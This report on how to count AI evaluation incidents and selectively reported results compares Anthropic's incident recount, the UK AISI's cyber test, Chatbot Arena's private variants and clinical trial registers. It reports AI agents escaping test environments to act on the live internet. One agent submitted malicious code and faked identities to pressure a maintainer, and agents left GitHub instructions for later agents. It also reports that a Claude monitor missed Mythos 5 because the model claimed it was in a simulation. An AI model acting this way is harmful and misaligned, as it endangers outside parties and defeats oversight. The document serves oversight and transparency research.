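Anthropic wanted to publish quickly and had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used an "agentic search", in which AI agents search the transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed the missing set in August while preparing files for METR, an independent organization that tests AI models. It then scanned the set and found the January run.

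The July search relied on an incomplete list, though nobody has shown that the search misread any of the 141,006 transcripts. Anthropic found the gap before METR began its investigation, because it had to hand its files to someone else.

The corrected total is seven runs in four incidents. The seventh run came from a set missing from the original count of 141,006, so the denominator has to include that set as well. If the set held 10,000 runs, the rate would be one in about 21,600. If it held 100,000, the rate would be one in about 34,400, which is lower than the original estimate even though Anthropic had found another problem.

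After finding the January run, Anthropic searched much more widely, in two stages:

1. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses.
2. It had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that the first stage flagged.

The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is much better evidence of completeness than the July search, because Anthropic no longer had to guess in advance which evaluations might have been connected.

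The 481 million figure counts transcripts, not evaluation runs. It includes transcripts from reinforcement learning and logs from subagents, the helper copies that a model can start to do part of a task. A run with 20 subagents might leave 21 transcripts. Dividing 481 million by seven gives a reassuring rate of one in 69 million, but that rate compares runs with transcripts.

The recovery of all four known incidents is also limited evidence that the scan is reliable. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four one time in 16. And Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan, so the scan was almost certain to find them.

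Using Claude as the reader in the second stage adds some doubt. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors, which also uses a Claude model, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. The large scan did find the incident, so it evidently worked better than this monitor. Still, an AI reader is most likely to miss a run that has equally persuasive reasoning and that nobody already knows about.

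The total also depends on how severe a case had to be for Anthropic to count it. In August it reported that models had exploited various faults in the setup of its internal test environments but hadn't compromised any outside system. Those cases aren't among the seven. If a law required developers to report every unexpected internet connection, the count from the same files could be much larger.

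Later counts may not be comparable either. Anthropic has since installed a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions as they happen. It blocks attempts to escape a test environment and ends the task. A run that would have been an incident in early 2026 might now be recorded as a blocked attempt, so the number of incidents could fall to zero even if the models attempt the same things.

### Ten runs out of 122 in Britain

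The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered its own incident the week Anthropic was preparing its announcement. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped the evaluation within an hour of the alert, then reviewed the full set of runs using automated scanning and expert analysis.

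In 10 of the 122 runs, AI agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI hadn't authorized. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

Ten of 122 runs is about 8%, nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate. Mythos 5 was involved in both counts, but the two organizations counted different things under different conditions.

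| | Anthropic's July search | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the total | 141,006, from many cyber evaluations | 122, from one exercise |
| Internet access | Open by mistake in the incidents, with prompts that denied it | Open on purpose |
| What counted as a problem | Claude gained access to a real organization's systems | An agent acted outside the scope of the test, successfully or not |
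| Problem runs | 6 | 10 |
| Rate | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 12 |

The difference in definitions alone could account for much of the gap between AISI's and Anthropic's counts. AISI counts the rejected code because the agent tried to get it accepted. Anthropic described incidents in which Claude gained access, so a failed attack on a real company would not be among its six. AISI's most serious attempts all failed, and its total might be close to zero under Anthropic's definition.

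AISI also calculated its rate from only the exercise in which it found the problem. That was appropriate for a report on that exercise, but a denominator chosen after a problem is found will nearly always give a high rate. If AISI had run 10,000 other cyber tests that year without a problem, the rate across all its cyber tests would be about one in 1,000. AISI has said it is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

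The task was also unusually likely to provoke rule-breaking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although it also saw the behaviour in some runs with correct instructions.

The mix of models matters as much as the conditions. AISI tested seven, and two of them accounted for all ten problem runs.

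| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, it would have had about 26 problem runs at the same rate. Without Mythos 5, it would have had one problem run in 79.

The runs behind these shares weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore have resulted from an earlier one. The usual formulas for statistical uncertainty assume independent runs, so they would make the 21% look more precise than it is.

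A count of zero is also hard to interpret without the number of runs. At the end of August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised a more detailed update but did not give the number of runs. As a rule of thumb, if nothing happens in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Zero in 100 runs is compatible with a rate of 3%, far above Anthropic's, while zero in 141,000 would rule out anything much above one in 47,000.

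### Meta's 27 private variants

Anthropic and AISI counted runs to find out how many had gone wrong. On Chatbot Arena, good results were reported without the number of attempts it took to get them.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena learn which two models they compared only after they vote. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, much as chess federations rate players. The score measures what users prefer, not safety, and a user might well prefer a model that gives clear instructions for something dangerous.

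Developers could also enter unreleased models under code names and collect votes on them in private. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued that this distorted the leaderboard, because a few large companies could test many variants, publish the best score and withdraw the others. Their most extreme example was Meta, which tested 27 private variants in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

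Meta hadn't published that number. The researchers collected battles, as the site calls its pairings, between January and March 2025, and asked the models who had made them. This method is not very reliable, because a model may name the wrong company, for instance if its training data includes another company's chatbot answers. The sample could also miss a variant that the site rarely showed. A variant that appears in one battle in 1,000 has about a 13% chance of being absent from 2,000 randomly chosen battles. The figure of 27 is therefore an estimate, and a wrong answer from a model could make it too high or too low.

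Singh and colleagues also tested how much a company could gain from extra entries. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, as if they were different models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069. The 17-point gap was due to chance, but a company could publish the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart.

In another experiment, the researchers trained versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data. On a test built from similar questions, the version with the most Arena data had more than twice the win rate of the version with the least. Companies that enter many models receive more of this data, so private testing may help them both choose which model to publish and train better-scoring ones.

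Singh and colleagues also checked whether the site's official list of retired models was complete. By looking at which models still appeared in battles, they concluded that 205 of 243 public models had in effect disappeared. The official list had only 47 names, so it left out most of the 205.

Several of the researchers had an interest in the outcome because they worked at Cohere, which made the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. But the two identical copies got different scores regardless of who submitted them.

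### The operators' reply

LMArena, which ran the site, disputed many of the paper's figures and its simulations of selective testing. It argued that every developer could submit models for private testing, so a company that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. It had described the practice publicly since March 2024. It also said the advantage from selection was small and would fade as users voted on the released model.

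Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to stop developers from withdrawing scores and to set a public limit on private variants. LMArena rejected publishing scores for unreleased models, arguing that the public couldn't use those models to check the results. It was more open to changing how it chose models for battles.

LMArena had revised its policies earlier that April because of Llama 4. Meta had advertised a very high score for Llama 4 Maverick, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy didn't match what it expected from developers.

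LMArena's point about fresh votes holds only if the released model collects those votes. The Maverick episode shows how much can go wrong when a different model does. The objection to publishing the scores of unreleased models doesn't apply to publishing the number of those models.

### What the best of ten looks like

Picking the highest of several scores introduces a bias, even if each score is unbiased on its own. If ten variants of a model are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. The standard deviation here measures the typical size of the errors.

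On the Arena's scale, a variant's score has a standard deviation of about 6 points after 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. The table applies this figure to different numbers of equally strong variants.

| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | In Arena points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7 |
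| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |

So LMArena was right that luck alone doesn't give a developer an enormous lead, at least when each variant gets thousands of votes. With 500 votes each, the standard deviation would be about 16 points, and the best of ten variants would score 24 points too high on average. Going from ten variants to 27 adds little to this error compared with going from one to ten.

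Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be deserved. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and luck adds error with the same standard deviation, the best of ten will appear about 22 points above the average. About half of that lead is real, and the rest should disappear when the same variant is tested again. A developer that wants an unbiased score should therefore choose the best variant with one set of votes and measure it with another.

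In a safety test, the most attractive result for a developer is the most reassuring one. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model 100 times each, and every version has a 5% chance of doing something harmful in each run. On average, the lowest of the ten results will be about 2%. If the developer publishes only that result, it will be reporting a real test accurately but making the rate of harmful behavior look less than half as high as it is.

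Small tests make this worse. With only 20 runs per version, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten versions will show no harmful action. The developer could then truthfully state, in its system card or in the assessment summaries that state law requires, that it saw no harmful behaviour in testing.

A developer can do the same with a single version by testing it with ten sets of questions, or repeating the same test on ten days, and keeping the best result. An engineer who looks for and fixes faults in a test only after a bad result will produce the same bias, even without intending to mislead anyone.

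An official who reads the published 2% can't correct for the selection without knowing that there were ten tests. An official who knows there were ten but has only the best result can make a rough correction, though it depends on assumptions about how much the versions differed. With all ten results, the official can see that they average about 5% and doesn't need a correction. The count of tests is therefore useful even if a developer won't release the results, and it is most reliable if the developer has to state it before the results are known, as with the advance registration of clinical trials.

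### Who held the records

Anthropic believed it had the full record of its runs. Irregular took part in the July review and was conducting its own investigation, but the public had to rely on Anthropic's own report for the figure of 141,006. Anthropic published a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so readers can examine one of the seven runs, but not the runs Anthropic cleared, where any incident the review missed would be.

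One incident also left a public trace. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14* of a newsletter about online investigations, describes how someone called Boyd identified the malicious package as mlflow-ui, probably in early August. This independently confirmed that Anthropic's account referred to something real. But Boyd was matching a package to an incident that Anthropic had already announced. To find an unannounced incident the same way, someone would have to recognize an AI evaluation among all the other malware on the registry.

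METR is better placed because its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet.

In a different METR project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An inspector with this kind of access might be able to confirm that a count is complete but not be allowed to publish the underlying list.

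Assessors with access can also find things that outsiders didn't know to ask about. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's assessment identified three unreleased Anthropic models, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026, and another unreleased model from 2022. The public methods in the earlier sections would not reliably have found these models.

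In Britain, the tester, AISI, held the record, and the developers didn't control it. AISI detected the behaviour, reviewed the runs and decided what to publish. In October AISI (2026) followed up with an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did, and Anthropic, which has different interests, carried out a separate one. However, AISI has records only of the tests it runs itself, so it couldn't tell a regulator how many similar tests Anthropic or OpenAI had carried out in-house.

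Knowledge was similarly divided on Chatbot Arena. Meta knew what its 27 variants were, and LMArena knew which ones had been on the site and how people had voted. Neither organization had published the list, so Singh and colleagues had to question the models. LMArena could have settled the number from its own files by showing, beside each public score, how many private entries the developer had tested first. That would have revealed nothing about how Meta built the variants.

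## How missing entries were found in clinical trial registers

Long before Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, drug companies could run several trials of a medicine and publish only the favorable ones. The remedy was to register trials publicly before anyone knew the results, so that people could see when a result was missing. Researchers have since used the register and the US drug regulator's files to count the missing results.

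### Registering trials before the results are known

By the early 2000s there was good evidence that companies were holding back unwelcome results from clinical trials, which test treatments on human volunteers. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) describes a $2.5 million lawsuit that GlaxoSmithKline settled in 2004 over trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thinking in children. Merck and Pfizer faced similar criticism over painkillers that raised the risk of heart disease.

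In 2005, leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register a trial at the start if they wanted to publish it later. Because a company can't know in advance which trials will go well, it has to register every trial it might want to publish, including those that end up failing.

Journals could refuse a paper but couldn't make anyone write one, whereas the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) made reporting results a legal duty. If the law covers a trial, its sponsor, the organization that starts and controls it, has to post the results on the public US register, ClinicalTrials.gov. The deadline is one year after the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the main outcome. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains that the duty applies whether the results are good or bad and whether the product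 is ever approved. A sponsor can therefore still have to post results for a drug it has abandoned, whereas a developer that shelves an AI model doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it in California or New York.

### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has its own records of trials. Turner and colleagues (2008) searched the medical literature for each trial in the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, a total of 74 trials with 12,564 patients, in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the breakdown.

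| The FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA considered only 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data.

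The published record was wrong in two ways. 23 trials were unpublished, and a reader could find them only with a list from outside the journals. The other 11 were published, but with better results than the FDA had found. Someone who counted publications would have put coverage at 69% and missed the discrepancies in those 11 trials.

The FDA had such a good list because companies needed its approval for their drugs. According to *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, a company must register a trial with the FDA in advance if it intends to use that trial to get a drug approved. The FDA therefore knows about the trial even if the results are disappointing and the company doesn't publish them.

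The list is also incomplete. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, another study based on FDA files, notes that those files omit trials carried out after approval. The material the FDA released also lacked the average change in patients' symptoms for nine trials that showed no significant benefit. Turner and colleagues worked from the files of approved drugs, so their count left out drugs abandoned by their makers, the closest medical equivalent to shelved AI models.

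Publication has improved since. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy: Updated comparisons* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 2008 analysis for four newer drugs, covering 30 trials and 13,747 patients. Journal articles agreed with the FDA's conclusion for all 15 positive trials and for seven of the 15 negative ones (47%). The 2022 paper gives the figure for negative trials of the older drugs as 11%, although the 2008 breakdown gives 3 of 36, or 8%. The newer drugs still looked about a fifth more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. The registration rules of 2005 and 2007 may have helped, but comparing older with newer drugs can't separate the rules' effect from that of other changes.

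Many trial results for vilazodone, one of the four drugs, still went missing. Journals published its maker's two positive trials, with 877 patients, but not the five negative trials, with 2,050 patients. Turner and colleagues list no public register number for any of the five, so someone who searched only ClinicalTrials.gov would probably have missed them too.

### Checking which results were overdue

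For trials that are on the public register, a computer can do most of the searching. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole register and wrote software to work out which trials owed results. On 16 September 2019 it contained 316,342 trials. They narrowed these down as follows:

| Step | Trials |
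|---|---|
| On the register | 316,342 |
| Outside the law as clarified by a 2016 rule | −294,817 |
| Covered, but not yet due | −16,650 |
| Due, but with an official certificate allowing a delay | −666 |
| Results due | 4,209 |

Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials, or 40.9%. They had posted results late for another 964, which brought the share with any results to 63.8%. The remaining 1,523 trials had no results. Half of all trials took longer than 424 days to report, 59 days past the deadline.

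Companies reported results on time more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors, and sponsors with many registered trials did so much more often than those with few. An organization that runs hundreds of trials can employ people to track deadlines. The US government had the worst record, reporting results on time for 31.4% of its own trials. Many of the missing results may therefore be due to poor administration rather than a wish to hide bad news, though the register doesn't record sponsors' motives.

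The software runs daily and lists each overdue trial on a public website, FDAAA TrialsTracker. When the site opened in February 2018, RAPS (2018), a professional society for people who work with medical regulators, reported that the site would rank sponsors and estimate the fines the FDA could have collected.

### Who decides whether the law covers a trial

The count of 4,209 depends on thousands of decisions about which trials to include, and those decisions rely on data supplied by the sponsors. The law was also unclear for about a decade. DeVito and colleagues mention two earlier studies. One from 2012 found that 22% of trials had reported, and one from 2015 found that 13.4% had reported within a year. Both included trials that the law didn't cover, because the register lacked the data needed to exclude them, so their figures can't show how much compliance had improved by 2019.

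The 2016 rule dealt with this by basing the definition on specific register fields, such as the type of study, its phase, its location and whether it tests a product the FDA regulates. Older trials lacked some of these fields, so the rule gave separate criteria for "probable" cases, which made up 79% of the 4,209 trials.

The law also holds sponsors to the dates they enter in the register. If a sponsor forgets to update a completion date and the trial appears overdue, the sponsor is in breach, even if the true date would have given it more time. This gives sponsors a good reason to keep the register accurate. An AI law could similarly treat a large model as reportable until its developer publishes a compute figure below the threshold.

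But the incentive is weaker for errors in the other direction. If a sponsor wrongly enters a covered trial as an early safety study, which the law exempts, the trial would be left off the list of overdue trials. Someone would notice the error only by comparing the entry with the trial's other documents.

ClinicalTrials.gov also records whether a trial is part of certain applications to the FDA, but keeps this confidential because it could reveal a company's commercial plans. DeVito and colleagues left out trials where this information would have decided whether the law applied, as well as trials with missing or inconsistent data. If a date lacked a day, they assumed the latest possible one.

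These choices protect sponsors from false accusations, but they can make the denominator too small. If 500 of the excluded trials were due and none had reported, the share with results would fall from 63.8% to 57%. A public tracker that names organizations should probably accept this undercount, but a regulator that can see the hidden field does not need to.

*Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that a court ruling in February 2020 extended the reporting duty to trials from 2007 to 2017, which the tracker's data did not yet include. In October 2020, the universities had 1,468 trials on the register without results. The tracker's data showed only four in breach of US law, but the study concluded that the true number was probably far higher.

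### The latest figures and the record of fines

In April 2026 the FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the studies "highly likely" to fall under the law and past their deadline had no results on the register. DeVito and colleagues' equivalent figure for 2019 was 36.2%. The two figures cover different groups of trials, so part of the apparent improvement could come from differences in definitions.

On 30 March, the FDA sent reminders, not formal notices of noncompliance, to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Citeline's *The FDA and trial results* warns that the mailing seems to have included trials with valid delay certificates and trials whose results were still under review. The FDA apparently couldn't produce an accurate list of noncompliant trials even with access to every field.

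The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial, at least ten times what New York can charge an AI developer that fails to register. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of the FDA imposing any fines. In 2026, RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* also found no fines listed for the previous five years.

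The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) petitioned the FDA to change this. The FDA agreed to publish its early warnings to sponsors but refused to commit to penalties, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

UAEM also contacted sponsors with poor records, using the tracker's data, to try to persuade them to comply. Its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that compliance among 39 of them rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. Some improved noticeably, while others stayed the same or got worse. UAEM gives no figure for similar sponsors it didn't contact, so the rise might have happened anyway.

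### What an AI evaluation leaves behind

Trials are easier to count than AI evaluations because a company can hardly run one alone.

| Possible witness | Clinical trial | Evaluation inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | Reviews the plan before volunteers join | Usually not involved |
| Regulator | Knows of trials meant to support an approval | Knows what the developer puts in its reports |
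| Funder | May hold a grant or contract | Usually the developer itself |
| People taking part | Volunteers, doctors and hospitals | Usually only the developer's staff |

An inspector who suspects that a hospital has failed to register trials can ask its ethics committee for a list of approvals. Someone looking for an unreported AI evaluation would have to search the developer's transcripts and job records. Comparing a developer's reported compute use with its computing capacity could expose a hidden training run, but most evaluations use far too little compute to be noticed this way.

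Outside testers are a partial exception because they have their own records. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

The other big difference is speed. A drug company can't plausibly register a year-long trial with hundreds of patients as new after seeing the results, but an AI developer could run a test in the morning and register the "plan" that afternoon. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) compares research on language software with epidemiology rather than clinical trials, for the related reason that both fields concentrate on analysing data.

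Researchers sometimes register clinical trials late too. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials and found that researchers had registered only 64% in advance. Late entries can be detected because the register shows when the trial began and when the entry appeared, but the start date of an AI evaluation may exist only in the developer's logs.

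### Proposals for AI evaluations

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval* (2026), propose the nearest equivalent to trial registration. They observe that recent system cards say very little about whether the developer ran other tests and left them out. Under their protocol, an evaluator would:

1. Set out the purpose of the evaluation, the methods, the planned analysis and a timetable.
2. Submit this plan to a repository that records the date, either publicly or in private.
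3. Run the tests and analyse the results.
4. Add a final report to the same record, explaining any departure from the plan.

If developers did this for every evaluation, an official could count the plans and the final reports and ask about any difference. But Carro and colleagues designed the protocol mainly to improve the quality of evaluations, particularly for small and medium-sized teams. They doubt that it covers everything a large developer has to do for a frontier model.

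*AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes a legal requirement instead. A developer registering a model would have to share the nature and results of the evaluations it had carried out, though the law wouldn't require particular ones. The developer couldn't report only its good scores, but without plans filed in advance, the government would have to trust that its list of evaluations was complete.

Other proposals concern the form of the report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what a developer should disclose about tests for chemical and biological dangers. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted voluntary practices for benchmark tests, including how to report the results.

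*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects published results and converts them to a common format. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For the typical benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for was available. For 98.2% of the model and benchmark combinations with a reported result, only one party had reported one, so there was no second report to compare it with.

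A standard form makes it much easier to see what is missing from a reported test, but it can't reveal a test that the developer never reported. Reuel and colleagues' tool gathers information that is already public, and they leave it to separate registration systems to record commitments made before a test.

Few people seem to be using such systems for benchmarks. According to the funding pitch for *PRML*, a tool for committing to test criteria in advance, the preregistration field in *Evaluation Cards* was empty for all 635 benchmarks. The tool's author has an interest in showing an unmet need, and an empty field doesn't prove that nobody registered a plan elsewhere. But it would be hard to build a denominator from these records today.

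### Cost, secrecy and changing tests

Carro and colleagues accept that registering a test under their protocol may take more work than writing a report at the end, but they argue that most of the planning has to happen anyway and that it is cheaper to find a flaw before running an expensive test. Reuel and colleagues are less optimistic, noting that evaluators have seldom adopted forms they had to fill in by hand. Their own tool therefore extracts information automatically. A regulator that only wanted a count could keep the burden low by asking for the model, the test, the planned number of runs and the date.

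Secrecy is a more serious concern, since a detailed plan for testing whether a model can help with biological weapons could itself be dangerous to publish. It could also reveal information about an unreleased model to competitors. Developers could instead register plans privately or publish only a hash of each plan, the kind of short code that inspectors could use to check training runs. Suppose a developer called Alder writes ten plans and publishes a hash of each. Nobody can work out the plans from the hashes, but when Alder releases a plan, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that Alder hasn't changed it. If Alder releases only three plans with their results, outsiders know that seven are outstanding. They wouldn't know about an eleventh test if Alder never published a hash for it.

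Some researchers also worry that a fixed plan will be out of date before anyone can use it, because models and tests change quickly. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* argues that choosing a model type too early can be needlessly restrictive, and proposes registering in two parts, starting with the broader questions. Carro and colleagues point out that evaluators may change a plan if they explain why.

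*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) uses the rapid release of models to limit p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives the desired answer. The researchers first tested 14 existing models, then registered their full method on 25 March 2026 and applied it to six models that came out later. They couldn't have seen the results before registering, because the six models weren't yet available to them.

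They also registered a rule for which future models would qualify: mid-tier conversational models from four named companies, listed on a particular website. Because the rule is set before testing starts, an outsider can use it to list the qualifying models and check whether any are missing from the results. Safety tests may be harder to fix in advance, since a hacking exercise that challenges one model can be too easy for the next. A developer also has access to its own model long before the public does, so it would have to register before training finished to give the same assurance.

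Carro and colleagues consider their protocol a poor fit for very urgent tests, purely exploratory work and well-established routine checks. These exceptions are reasonable in a voluntary protocol, but in a legal duty they would let a developer leave out an awkward test by calling it exploratory.
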